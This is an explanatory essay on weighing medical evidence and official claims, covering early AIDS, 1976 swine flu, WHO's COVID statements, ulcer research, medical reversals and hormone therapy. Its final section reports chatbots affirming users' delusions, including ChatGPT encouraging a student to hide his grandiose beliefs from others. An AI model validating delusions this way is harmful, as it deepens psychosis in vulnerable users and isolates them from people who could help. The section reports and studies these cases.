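CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981), the first published report of AIDS, appeared in the agency's weekly bulletin on 5 June 1981. The two-page report described five men aged 29 to 36, two of whom had died. Doctors at three Los Angeles hospitals had treated them for the same lung infection since the previous October.

The five men had Pneumocystis pneumonia, which in the United States almost exclusively affected people with severely weakened immune systems. Four of them had been healthy, and the fifth had recovered from a cancer three years earlier. Five cases of ordinary pneumonia would have been unremarkable in a city the size of Los Angeles. But even if we generously assume that chance would produce an average of 0.1 patients like these there over those eight months, the probability of five or more would be about 1 in 13 million.

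The diagnoses were also hard to dispute, because doctors had confirmed all five by biopsy. They had tested the immune cells of three of the men and found a profound weakness in all three. The five men did not know one another and had no known contacts in common, so a single local accident was unlikely to explain the cases.

CDC also had other evidence, according to a 1996 note by James Curran, who had led its AIDS task force. The agency was the only American supplier of pentamidine, an unlicensed drug for this pneumonia. The employee who handled orders had noticed requests for similar patients in New York and told the agency's scientists. Those requests did not depend on the Los Angeles doctors' observations, so they greatly strengthened the case that something new was happening.

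The 1981 report was much less informative about the cause. It suggested that a "common exposure" had damaged the men's immune systems, and considered cytomegalovirus, a widespread virus that all five carried. But 94% of the homosexual men in an earlier study had antibodies to that virus, and the report drew no firm conclusion about its role. Because all five men were homosexual, it also suggested a link to "some aspect of a homosexual lifestyle" or a sexually transmitted disease. By the end of 1982, doctors had found cases among women, people who injected drugs, people with haemophilia and infants. Anyone who had treated the description of the first five patients as a definition of the disease would have missed these cases.

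The first report's only advice was to consider this pneumonia in previously healthy homosexual men who were short of breath. The Public Health Service gave stronger advice in 1983, 21 months after that report and before anyone had published the discovery of HIV. It recommended avoiding sex with people who had or might have AIDS, and asked people at increased risk not to donate blood. By 1996, 343,000 Americans with AIDS had died.

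### The pandemic that never came, 1976

Five years earlier, American officials had acted much faster on what looked like a stronger signal. In February 1976, laboratories found an unfamiliar flu virus, resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Blood tests showed that it had spread from person to person, infecting more than 200 recruits, and that people under 50 had no antibodies to it. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), co-written by David Sencer, who was the CDC's director in 1976, recounts the decisions that followed.

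The outbreak in one crowded barracks was good evidence that a new virus could pass between people, but it could not show whether the virus would cause a pandemic, which the government needed to know. Investigators searched the surrounding communities and found only the usual winter strain.

In March an advisory committee recommended vaccinating the whole population, although one member wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead. A memo to the health secretary argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". The government also faced a deadline, because manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. Once they did, they could not have resumed production for several months.

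The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn, and no pandemic came. Its budget was $137 million, though many newspapers reported $1.9 billion, the size of the larger bill that contained it. The programme's surveillance system then found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill. Later studies estimated about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean roughly 450 cases. Officials halted the programme on 16 December, and in February the new health secretary dismissed Sencer.

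The action threshold from the AstraZeneca case helps show that making the vaccine was a good decision but injecting it before a second outbreak was a bad one. Suppose vaccination would have prevented 20,000 deaths in a pandemic. With even a 2% chance of a pandemic, the vaccine would save an average of 400 lives, which easily justified making it before the roosters were gone. But that deadline applied only to making the vaccine, so the injections could have waited.

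Sencer and Millar reply that the virus might have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. They also point out that in 1918 the main wave came months after the first outbreak, so a quiet summer was only weakly reassuring. They still prefer overreacting to underreacting when lives are at stake, but concede that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate". At 4.5 million people a week, a stockpile would have protected many people, but probably not most, before a pandemic peaked. The one committee member who preferred stockpiling had a reasonable case, which grew stronger with each month without new infections.

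### "No clear evidence", 14 January 2020

On 14 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) tweeted that China's first inquiries into a new coronavirus in Wuhan had found "no clear evidence" that it spread between people. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology written for the US Congress, lets readers distinguish what was public that day from what only some people in China knew.

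| What had happened by 14 January | Who knew |
|---|---|
| A Wuhan doctor had reported pneumonia in three members of one family on 27 December | Her hospital and the district health authority |
| Hospital staff in Wuhan had been falling ill since December | Staff in Wuhan; Chinese authorities acknowledged infections on 20 January |
| A Chinese health official had said that limited transmission "cannot be excluded" | Visiting experts from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao |
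| Wuhan had reported 41 cases, one death, no infected staff and no new cases since 3 January | The public |
| Scientists had published the genome of the new coronavirus | The public |
| A traveller from Wuhan had fallen ill in Thailand | The public |

Of the four meanings of "no evidence", WHO's tweet best fits the one in which investigators had looked, but not long or thoroughly enough to find much. The authorities in Wuhan had less excuse for the phrase, because they had evidence, such as the family cluster, and either discounted it or did not pass it on.

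The tweet should have moved a well-informed reader's estimate only slightly. SARS, a disease caused by a related virus, had spread between people in 2002 and 2003, so suppose an expert gave the new virus a 50% chance of doing the same. Suppose also that a preliminary investigation would report "no clear evidence" 95% of the time if the virus did not spread between people, and 60% of the time if it did, since a family can also fall ill from a shared source. The likelihood ratio is then 0.63, and the expert's estimate falls to 39%. It should fall even less if officials would have concealed infections among hospital staff.

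WHO said something closer to this on the same day. According to WHO's later timeline (2020), its officials told a press briefing that limited transmission was "certainly possible", based on experience with similar diseases. But China Daily (2020) quotes Maria Van Kerkhove, the WHO scientist who gave the warning, as adding that it was "very clear right now" that there was no sustained transmission. The 41 cases were too few to make that clear. According to a *Guardian* account cited by Business Insider, WHO sent the tweet because some of its staff were uncomfortable with Van Kerkhove's warnings.

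Many readers later took the tweet as a denial. For example, Givas (2020) wrote in the Fox News article *WHO haunted by January tweet saying China found no human transmission* that Chinese officials had "claimed there had been no human transmissions". Similar official reassurance had practical consequences in Wuhan, where more than 40,000 households held a shared banquet on 18 January. The mayor later explained that the city had judged transmission between people to be limited.

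WHO changed its position within days. On 16 January it tweeted that it could not exclude limited transmission, because some patients had no apparent link to the suspected market, as Science Chronicle (2020) reported. Its regional office announced evidence of limited transmission on 19 January, and China confirmed transmission the next day. By 23 January a WHO committee had an early estimate that each patient infected 1.4 to 2.5 others, according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). Wuhan's case count stayed at 41 for almost a week during a provincial political congress, and later rose from 62 to 198 in one day. Most of that rise must have come from better testing and reporting, since the virus could not have spread so quickly.

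### "NOT airborne", 28 March 2020

WHO's second statement was more emphatic and took much longer to correct. On 28 March WHO (2020) tweeted, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It explained that the virus travelled mainly in droplets too heavy to hang in the air, and advised people to stay a metre apart, disinfect surfaces and wash their hands. WHO had issued a scientific brief on the subject the day before and updated it the day after. WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020) shows what evidence the organisation had:

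- An analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission.
- Researchers at some hospitals had found no genetic material from the virus in the air around patients.
- In a laboratory experiment, the virus had persisted in fine airborne particles for up to three hours. WHO gave this little weight because a powerful machine had produced the particles, not a coughing patient.
- The US and European disease-control agencies advised hospitals to take airborne precautions whenever they cared for COVID-19 patients. WHO advised this only for procedures that produce fine particles, such as inserting a breathing tube.

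A reader of the tweet would assume that good studies had tested for airborne spread and found none, but the brief does not support that and calls for further studies. The Chinese analysis was large but probably had little power to detect airborne spread, because large droplets and fine particles both mostly infect people nearby. Investigators tracing patients' close contacts would see much the same pattern either way. The evidence better fits two other meanings of the phrase, that hardly anyone had looked properly and that WHO had discounted the existing laboratory evidence.

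Part of the dispute was about the word "airborne". WHO reserved it for particles smaller than 5 micrometres that can travel more than a metre. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, an essay critical of WHO, describes particles of 5 to 100 micrometres that can also travel several metres. WHO's own graphic warned that people within a metre of a patient could catch it by "breathing in the virus", which many people would call airborne transmission. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) recounts that WHO's Director-General had called the virus airborne in February, then corrected himself and said he had used a "military word".

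The wording mattered because droplets and fine particles call for different precautions. People who believed the tweet had good reason to wash their hands and keep their distance, but little reason to open a window or worry about a crowded room where everyone stood a metre apart. In July 2020 Health Policy Watch's *WHO remains open to evidence of airborne transmission in COVID-19 pandemic* noted that the droplet theory had also kept WHO from taking a strong position on masks. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) calls the initial infection-control guidance for hospitals flawed because it did not consider how much the virus also spread through fine particles.

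In a new brief on 9 July 2020, WHO acknowledged some airborne transmission and advised people to avoid poorly ventilated spaces. Health Policy Watch's *WHO admits airborne transmission of SARS-CoV-2 is occurring* reports that the aerosol researcher Donald Milton welcomed the advice on ventilation but objected that WHO still recommended masks only within a metre of other people. The full change took much longer, and in April 2022 *Nature* published "Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne".

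### Should official bodies wait for consensus?

The risk-communication specialist Peter Sandman partly defended WHO in comments to *Nature*. Sandman (2022) argues in *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long to Acknowledge* that WHO's job on scientific questions is to certify what most experts think, so its statements naturally lag behind new evidence. Most infectious-disease experts did favour droplet transmission in March 2020, and an organisation that promoted every minority view would soon be useless as a guide to the consensus.

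WHO also had reasons to fear false alarms. Bird flu, SARS and the related disease MERS had all looked as if they might cause a pandemic, but none did. The 2009 swine flu did cause one, but it was so mild that European politicians accused WHO of promoting a "fake pandemic" to sell vaccines. Hospitals were also short of respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter fine particles, so advice to wear one around every patient would have been impossible to follow in many places.

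These are reasons to be cautious about what to recommend, but they do not justify the word "FACT". If respirators were scarce, WHO could have said so and explained who needed them most. Sandman would have accepted a tweet that began "Most experts believe". He points out that overconfident officials find it harder to change their minds later, or to admit that they have.

Other critics want to change the default assumption. The Independent Panel, which reviewed the pandemic response for WHO's member states in 2021, concluded that WHO could have told countries to assume human-to-human transmission from the start. It proposed making the same assumption about any new respiratory pathogen of this type unless evidence shows otherwise. Kriebel, Kim and Greenhalgh (2025), in *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, support this and extend it to airborne spread. They argue that health agencies worry too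 much about false alarms and too little about missing real dangers. Greenhalgh had already taken a side in the airborne debate in an earlier paper with colleagues, so the two papers should not count as independent criticism.

The usual objection to such precaution is that every action has its own risks, and "better safe than sorry" does not specify how much to do. The 1976 programme illustrates the problem. Kriebel and colleagues answer that precaution requires comparing a wide range of options, including cheaper ones. That seems right, but it means the principle alone rarely settles a decision. In January 2020, telling hospitals to assume that the virus could spread between people would have cost little if the assumption had been wrong. Vaccinating a whole country is much more expensive and needs better evidence.

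*Heuristic*, a post on the LessWrong forum, suggests a quick test of official wording by replacing "no evidence" with "no reason". The statement "there is no reason to think this virus spreads between people" would have been obviously false on 14 January 2020, given SARS. The test works less well for people who know little about a subject. One commenter noted that someone who had not read the research could not tell whether there was "no reason" to think vaccines cause autism.

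### How much earlier does AI detect outbreaks?

Software now collects much of the information used in event-based surveillance. HealthMap has searched online news for disease reports since 2006, and the European disease-control agency's Epitweetr monitors social media, according to the 2025 review *AI-driven epidemic intelligence*. The best-known success is that of BlueDot, a Canadian company. *From fragmented to integrated surveillance in LMICs*, a 2026 review, repeats the common claim that BlueDot warned of COVID-19 nine days before WHO.

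WHO's own timeline makes that lead look much smaller. The nine days run from 31 December to 9 January, when WHO announced that a new coronavirus had caused the outbreak. But WHO's China office and its automated news-monitoring system both picked up the Wuhan cluster on 31 December, and WHO tweeted about it on 4 January. So BlueDot was about four days ahead of WHO's first public statement, but not ahead of WHO's own detection. The nine-day figure also leaves out how many of the company's other warnings were false alarms.

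Recent evaluations are more informative but still limited. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people*, a 2026 article, cites a system that combines several data sources. The system detected 83.3% of outbreaks, a median of 9.3 days before official confirmation, and 76.9% of its alerts were correct. These percentages match 10 detections out of 12 outbreaks and 10 correct alerts out of 13, so the test may have been very small. The share of correct alerts also depends on how common outbreaks are. If outbreaks were a tenth as common and the system still produced three false alarms, about one alert in four would be correct.

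A Dutch system called ERNIE uses a language model to look for unusual patterns in family doctors' notes. *AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care* (2025) reports that ERNIE found a small cluster of consultations from February 2020, before the first confirmed Dutch case of COVID-19. This is promising because the system did not need a diagnostic code for the new disease. But the researchers ran it on old records and already knew that an epidemic had followed. In real time, someone would have had to pick out that cluster from whatever else the system flagged.

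Other AI tools help once staff suspect an outbreak. *Artificial intelligence enhances genomic surveillance in healthcare outbreak investigations* (2026) tested one that searches hospital records for the route an infection took. The tool found 223 of the 292 links human reviewers had identified (76.4%), and in 3.8% of cases it found a route they had missed.

False alarms still take up staff time because people have to check them. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* (2026) notes that they strain health departments that have few epidemiologists. Publicity can also mislead software, much as it distorts reports of side effects. Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from web searches and greatly overestimated them, partly because news coverage led people to search.

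Automated systems also depend on someone noticing the patients and writing about them. The online report that alerted WHO's headquarters to the Wuhan cluster was a machine translation of a Chinese news story, which journalists had based on leaked notices to hospitals. Four days earlier, Zhang Jixian, the doctor who treated the family of three, had told her superiors that the patients probably had an infectious disease.

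## Stomach ulcers and the record of overturned medical practice

Zhang's warning in Wuhan proved right within weeks, but Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, two Australian doctors, waited about ten years for their profession to accept that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. People who distrust medical consensus often cite their story, and a user might tell an AI assistant that experts laughed at Warren and Marshall too. To judge that argument, an assistant needs to know what evidence the experts had at the time and how often challenges to a consensus succeed.

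### From two letters to standard treatment

Peptic ulcers are open sores in the stomach or in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. *Pylori Story #1*, a PLOS blog post by the researcher Hilda Bastian, estimates that ulcers once affected perhaps 10% of people in developed countries and killed about 5 in 100,000 a year. Most specialists thought stomach acid was the main cause.

In 1979 Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed spiral bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. Thagard, a philosopher, recounts in *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (1997) that two researchers had already reported bacteria alongside ulcers in 1975 but had failed to grow them. Marshall, a trainee doctor, began working with Warren in 1981. That September he gave an antibiotic to a patient with unexplained abdominal pain, whose symptoms and stomach inflammation then disappeared. Warren and Marshall described the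 bacterium, now called Helicobacter pylori, in two letters that *The Lancet* published together in 1983.

Their first systematic study covered 100 patients due for an endoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the stomach through a flexible tube. Separate departments recorded the endoscopy results and the bacteria, so neither finding could influence the other. All 13 patients with a duodenal ulcer had the bacterium. If half of all such patients carried it anyway, the chance of finding it in all 13 would be about 1 in 8,000.

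Coincidence was therefore unlikely, but the bacteria might have settled in tissue that was already damaged instead of causing the damage. Either would produce the same association, so the study could hardly distinguish between them. Marshall and Warren acknowledged in 1984 that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect, and wrote only that the bacterium was "probably" a cause of ulcers.

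Marshall then tested on himself whether the bacteria were a cause of disease or a result of it. In July 1984, after an examination had found no bacteria in his stomach, he drank a culture of them in beef broth, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut feeling*. A week later he was vomiting and had headaches and foul breath. An examination after ten days found that the bacteria had established themselves. On the fourteenth day he started an antibiotic, and the symptoms ended within 24 hours.

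Marshall's self-experiment was much better evidence than an ordinary case report, because he chose the exposure in advance and examined his stomach before and after it. It showed that the bacterium could infect and inflame an apparently healthy stomach. But it did not show that the bacterium causes ulcers, because he took the antibiotic before one could develop.

The first substantial test of treatment ran from 1985 to 1987. Marshall and colleagues recruited 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers and randomly assigned them to cimetidine, which reduces stomach acid, or a bismuth compound. Each patient also received either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. Bismuth with tinidazole worked best, clearing the infection in 20 of 27 patients. After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of the patients who no longer had detectable bacteria and 61% of those still infected.

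The researchers assigned the drugs but could not control whose infection would clear, so that comparison was not randomised. Bismuth might also have healed ulcers by some means other than clearing the infection. That explanation became hard to maintain after other groups healed ulcers and prevented relapses with various antibiotics.

In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health convened a panel of 14 experts who had not taken sides. They heard 22 researchers, including sceptics, and concluded that ulcer patients infected with *Helicobacter pylori* need antimicrobial drugs.

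### Did doctors refuse to listen?

Weintraub (2010), in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, tells the popular version of the story, in which the medical elite were wrong about ulcers and "didn't want to hear otherwise". Marshall gave himself gastritis (an inflamed stomach), not the ulcer in the title. Weintraub also writes that Marshall knew of a simple treatment while patients were bleeding to death, but tinidazole alone failed in the later trial because the bacteria quickly became resistant, and even the best combination left about a quarter of patients infected. Doctors who believed Marshall in 1983 would still have needed trials to find drugs that worked reliably.

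The bacterial theory did meet resistance, however. In 1983 the Australian Gastroenterological Society rejected Marshall's submission to its meeting, and *The Lancet*'s reviewers were negative about the 1984 paper. Specialists in digestive diseases, who already had a theory based on acid, were more sceptical than microbiologists. Several microbiologists heard Marshall speak in Brussels in 1983 and began finding the bacterium in their own patients. A Vanderbilt University page describes the United States as particularly slow to accept the bacterial theory.

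But Thagard calls the evidence that the bacterium caused ulcers "meager" in the mid-1980s. Even specialists who were interested in the idea disliked conference talks that promoted it without careful experiments. By 1989 researchers had published well over 100 papers on it, and some who set out to refute Marshall confirmed the link instead. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the profession refused to listen. Thagard talked to both Marshall and Warren, who had little reason to play down the opposition they had faced.

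Acceptance among researchers roughly followed the evidence, but funding and everyday practice were slower. Drug companies had little reason to pay for trials of generic antibiotics, so many early experimenters used money from other projects. In 1996, two years after the panel's statement, many doctors were still prescribing antacids instead of antibiotics. In 1985, an assistant could accurately have called the theory plausible but untested. By 1996, an assistant that relied only on common practice would have given patients bad advice.

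### How often trials overturn standard practice

The ulcer story is a single case, so it cannot show how often a consensus is wrong. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) looked for a rate by reviewing every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 articles about medical practices, 363 tested the existing standard of care and the rest tested something new. A result counted as a reversal if the existing practice proved no better than a lesser treatment. HospiMedica's *Reversal of established medical practice common* reports that 146 of the 363 articles were reversals (40%), 138 reaffirmed the practice (38%) and the rest were inconclusive.

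*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 reversals among about 3,000 trials. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applied a similar method to leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. The reversal rate depends heavily on which set of trials is used as the denominator.

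| Review | Reversals | Share of all articles or trials reviewed | Share of those testing existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 146 | 11% of 1,344 | 40% of 363 |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 13% of about 3,000 | perhaps 40–50% |
| Cancer journals | 64 | 4% of 1,542 | 13% of 495 |

The range for Herrera-Perez and colleagues is a rough estimate that assumes 27% to 32% of the trials they reviewed tested existing practice, as in the other two reviews.

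These figures don't measure the share of all medical practice that doesn't work, though Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) treated one as if it did, stating that "about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective". The 363 articles covered only practices that somebody had chosen to test. Researchers are more likely to run a trial when they already doubt a treatment, and they don't run trials to find out whether insulin helps people with type 1 diabetes.

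Suppose that 100 of 1,000 common practices are useless. If researchers test half of the useless ones and 8% of the 900 sound ones, they will run 50 trials of useless practices and 72 of sound ones. About 41% of the trials will then find a reversal, although only 10% of the practices are useless. Journals that prefer surprising results would raise the figure further. But untested practices may rest on weaker evidence than tested ones, so trials could also understate the true rate. It could therefore be higher or lower than 40%.

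Some reversals are themselves mistaken. The cancer review started with 68 candidate reversals and looked for systematic reviews of the same practices. Those systematic reviews confirmed 20 of the reversals and refuted four, which the researchers then removed. Three had inconclusive reviews, and 41 had no suitable review. If those 41 contained the same proportion of errors as the 24 with a clear verdict, about seven of them would be wrong.

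The reversals also differ from the challenges that assistants hear about from users. In most of them, a controlled trial found that a treatment doctors believed in was useless. They do not show that anecdotes overturned a consensus 40% of the time. When a user cites the 40% figure in favour of an untested remedy, the figure actually counts against the remedy, because many of the reversed treatments had also seemed to work to the doctors who used them. It is a reason to expect disappointment from any treatment that lacks good trials.

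### Why famous dissenters are a poor guide

Even a long list of dissenters who proved right is weak evidence that the next dissenter is right. Suppose that 1,000 doctors challenge a consensus over several decades and that 20 of them are right. Historians and journalists later write about 15 of those 20, because a vindicated outsider makes a good story, but about only five of the 980 who were wrong. Of the 20 dissenters a reader then knows about, 75% were right, compared with 2% of all 1,000.

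Andrew Wakefield's challenge is among the few failed ones that people remember, mainly because his theory about MMR did so much harm. Most failed challenges end as a paper that nobody follows up. To estimate fairly how often challenges succeed, researchers would have to start with a complete set, such as every letter in *The Lancet* in 1983 that proposed a new cause of disease, and find out what became of each one. Even then, they may not get a precise rate, since nobody had properly tested most of the case reports that Loke's group followed.

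Expert rejection would be a sign that a challenger is right, as some people believe, only if experts rejected correct challenges more often than incorrect ones. Suppose they reject 60% of the correct ones, which would be a poor record, and 95% of the incorrect ones. Rejection would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.63, so it would count modestly against the challenger.

Marshall and Warren stood out because other people could check their claim. A microbiologist in another country could take a stomach sample, stain it and look for the bacteria. By the end of the 1980s, a treatment trial had also tested the claim and could have gone against them. An assistant told that "they laughed at Marshall" should ask whether independent groups have repeated the new finding and whether anyone has run a test that could have counted against it.

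### What does the consensus rest on?

The chance that a challenger is right also depends on the evidence for the position being challenged. The figures below are illustrative guesses. They assume that if the consensus about a disease's cause is wrong, any particular rival theory has a one-in-five chance of being correct. The last column shows the effect of new evidence as strong as the three reports about the migraine tablet, which had a likelihood ratio of 20.

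| What the consensus rests on | Chance that it is wrong | Chance that the rival is right | Chance after the new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large trials of the same question | 1% | 0.2% | 4% |
| Extrapolation from other patients, doses or drugs | 10% | 2% | 29% |
| Habit or a plausible mechanism | 30% | 6% | 56% |

With the same evidence, a rival theory is improbable in the first row and more likely than not in the last. In disputes with only one alternative, such as whether a standard treatment works at all, the second column is the rival theory's prior probability, and the final figures rise to 17%, 69% and 90%. The 30% for habit is lower than Prasad and colleagues' 40% because researchers tend to test the practices they doubt most.

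Counting the experts or guidelines that support a position is a poor substitute for this grading. Fifty guidelines that all cite the same trial provide little more evidence than the trial itself. WHO's early statement on airborne transmission had wide expert support but was based on little direct testing.

Some parts of a consensus can also have better support than others. Doctors in the early 1980s had good evidence that acid-reducing drugs heal ulcers, and the discovery of the bacterium didn't change that. They had much weaker grounds for thinking that infection played no part, because hardly anyone had looked for it. The belief that a certain kind of person gets ulcers had even less support. PLOS quotes two doctors who in 1937 described the typical patient as having a "long thin face" and a "sharpened nose". In 1995, 90% of Americans still blamed stress for ulcers.

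### Hormone therapy at menopause

Medical opinion on hormone therapy has changed direction twice since 2000. Before 2002, many doctors thought that replacing the oestrogen women lose at menopause would protect the heart as well as relieve hot flushes. They relied heavily on observational studies in which women who took hormones had less heart disease, but those women may have been healthier to begin with.

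A large American trial then tested a pill that combined oestrogen with progestin, a second hormone. ABC News' *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (2026) reports that in 2002 the investigators stopped it early because the pill was linked to breast cancer, blood clots and other serious problems. The FDA gave the whole class of drugs a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American label. CancerNetwork's *FDA Removes Black Box Warning for Breast Cancer and Other Indications* (2026) dates the boxed warning about breast cancer to 2003.

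The trial was strong evidence about that pill and the women who took it, but the warning also covered skin patches and vaginal creams, some of which deliver far less hormone to the bloodstream. Applying the overall result to every age group was another extrapolation. If a drug raised the risk of heart disease for women in their seventies but not for those in their fifties, the average increase in a trial that combined them would be too low for the older women and too high for the younger ones.

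A new analysis of the 2002 data, published in September 2025, found roughly this pattern. Women in their fifties had no increased risk of heart problems, while women in their seventies did, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). Results for women in their sixties were unclear, and the researchers advised caution.

In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove most of the boxed warnings. An expert panel that the agency convened in July had recommended this (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause*). In February 2026 the FDA approved the first six new labels, which no longer have boxed statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. The agency cited randomised studies in which women who started treatment within ten years of menopause had fewer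 fractures and a lower risk of death. It also argued that too few women were using the drugs. In 2020, about 41 million American women were aged 45 to 64, but only about 2 million of roughly that age received a prescription.

The FDA revised the labels of three more oestrogen patches on 30 October 2026, bringing the total to nine products. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) notes that warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in the prescribing information. The Medical Letter adds that oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining for women who take them without a progestin. An assistant would therefore be wrong to tell a user that "the FDA has found that hormones don't cause breast cancer", or to repeat the 2003 warning from old training data.

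The way the FDA made the change drew criticism. EconoTimes, citing the *Guardian*, reports that the agency did not convene an advisory committee in 2025 or 2026, and that officials at the October briefing said they could provide the supporting evidence later. Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, warned that the broad changes could make risks less visible to patients who have had hormone-sensitive cancers.

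Robert F. Kennedy Jr. oversaw both the FDA's decision and the CDC's new page on vaccines and autism. An assistant that judged official statements by who was in charge would have to distrust both equally. But unlike the CDC's change, part of the FDA's decision is supported by new evidence, the randomised data broken down by age. Independent doctors have moved in the same direction. In October 2026 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists issued its first new guidance on menopause symptoms in 12 years, in which it stressed the importance of hormone therapy. JoAnn Manson, a professor of medicine at Harvard, told the Associated Press that the guidance was similar to other medical organisations' guidelines and that hormones should be the first treatment for moderate to severe symptoms, though they do not suit all women.

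The evidence is strongest for treating troublesome symptoms in women who start soon after menopause. It is weaker for long-term use of the newer products, which the 2002 trial did not test. The Medical Letter expects the new labels to increase use among perimenopausal and younger postmenopausal women, and says long-term safety data for this group "would be welcome".

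## Reports of psychosis in heavy chatbot users

Reports that long conversations with AI chatbots can make people psychotic have not yet been confirmed or refuted, unlike the claims that bacteria cause ulcers and that the 1976 swine flu would spread. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, which can involve delusions (fixed false beliefs), hallucinations or disordered thinking. The press calls these cases "AI psychosis", although most of the patients have delusions and few other symptoms. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist interviewed in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, prefers "AI-associated psychosis", because the popular term implies that AI caused the illness.

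### From a prediction to the first patients

In August 2023, before the cases emerged, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial suggesting that chatbots could contribute to delusions in people prone to them. He calls this a "gut feeling" he had after trying ChatGPT, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. The editorial described imaginary patients, including one who had stayed up all night with a chatbot, devised a plan to save the planet and emailed it to Al Gore.

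Newspapers and magazines reported many cases in 2025. The German review *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025) retells the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of a 56-year-old man in Connecticut with a history of harmful drinking and a suicide attempt. ChatGPT's replies confirmed his feeling that people were watching him, and the case ended in death. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) mentions a review that found 17 possible cases in the media, but cautions that nobody had validated them clinically. According to the online encyclopedia article *Chatbot psychosis*, the psychiatrist Keith Sakata reported treating 12 patients in 2025, mostly young adults with underlying vulnerabilities.

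Doctors then began to publish individual cases, and most of these patients had other possible causes of psychosis. A 26-year-old woman came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had depression and took a stimulant for attention deficit disorder, and *Lost in Delusion* (2026) notes that she had missed 36 hours of sleep. Three months later she resumed long conversations with the chatbot and the delusions returned. This resembles a side effect that returns when a patient restarts a drug, but PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* adds that she had again lost sleep while travelling.

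A man in his thirties had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol before ChatGPT affirmed his "spiritual awakening". *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, some of which suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, which could point to a physical illness.

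### A patient with no history of mental illness

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026) describes a stronger case. A Danish student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT's replies supported these beliefs and encouraged him to hide them from people who would not understand. He contacted several politicians and spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament. His family took him to hospital about three months after he uploaded the diary.

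His psychiatrist read the full chat log, which is much better evidence than a relative's memory. The student's smartwatch also showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night, so lack of sleep is a less likely explanation for him than for the woman. The report agrees with the student that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT, but acknowledges that nobody can know this.

They are probably too confident. Everyone who has a first episode had none before it, and people often have their first in early adulthood. The student was also under strain from his thesis and serious illness in his family. Asking a chatbot to analyse 200 pages of his diary might itself have been an early sign of mania. He kept using ChatGPT in hospital, where its replies still confirmed his delusions, yet his symptoms seemed to subside within days. He later admitted hiding his delusions so that he could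 go home, so this apparent recovery is weak evidence that the chatbot wasn't sustaining his symptoms.

The case resembles Østergaard's imaginary patient, and his prediction deserves some credit. However, grandiose plans and messages to politicians are typical of mania with or without a chatbot. Østergaard also co-wrote the report, so it is not an independent test of his idea. The student came forward only after reading a newspaper article about such delusions, and such publicity inflates the number of reports, as it did with MMR.

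### What larger studies found

Østergaard's group had already searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. Eleven of these cases mainly involved delusions, and the others included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as to keep them company or to understand their symptoms. Staff had not asked patients systematically about chatbots, so the study could find only what they happened to write down. Østergaard thinks many more cases went undetected, but also that growing awareness among staff explains part of the increase over time.

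*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search of records from 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, covering December 2022 to April 2026. Chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis in 28 of these patients, or 0.013%. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and set off new symptoms in three who had previously been healthy.

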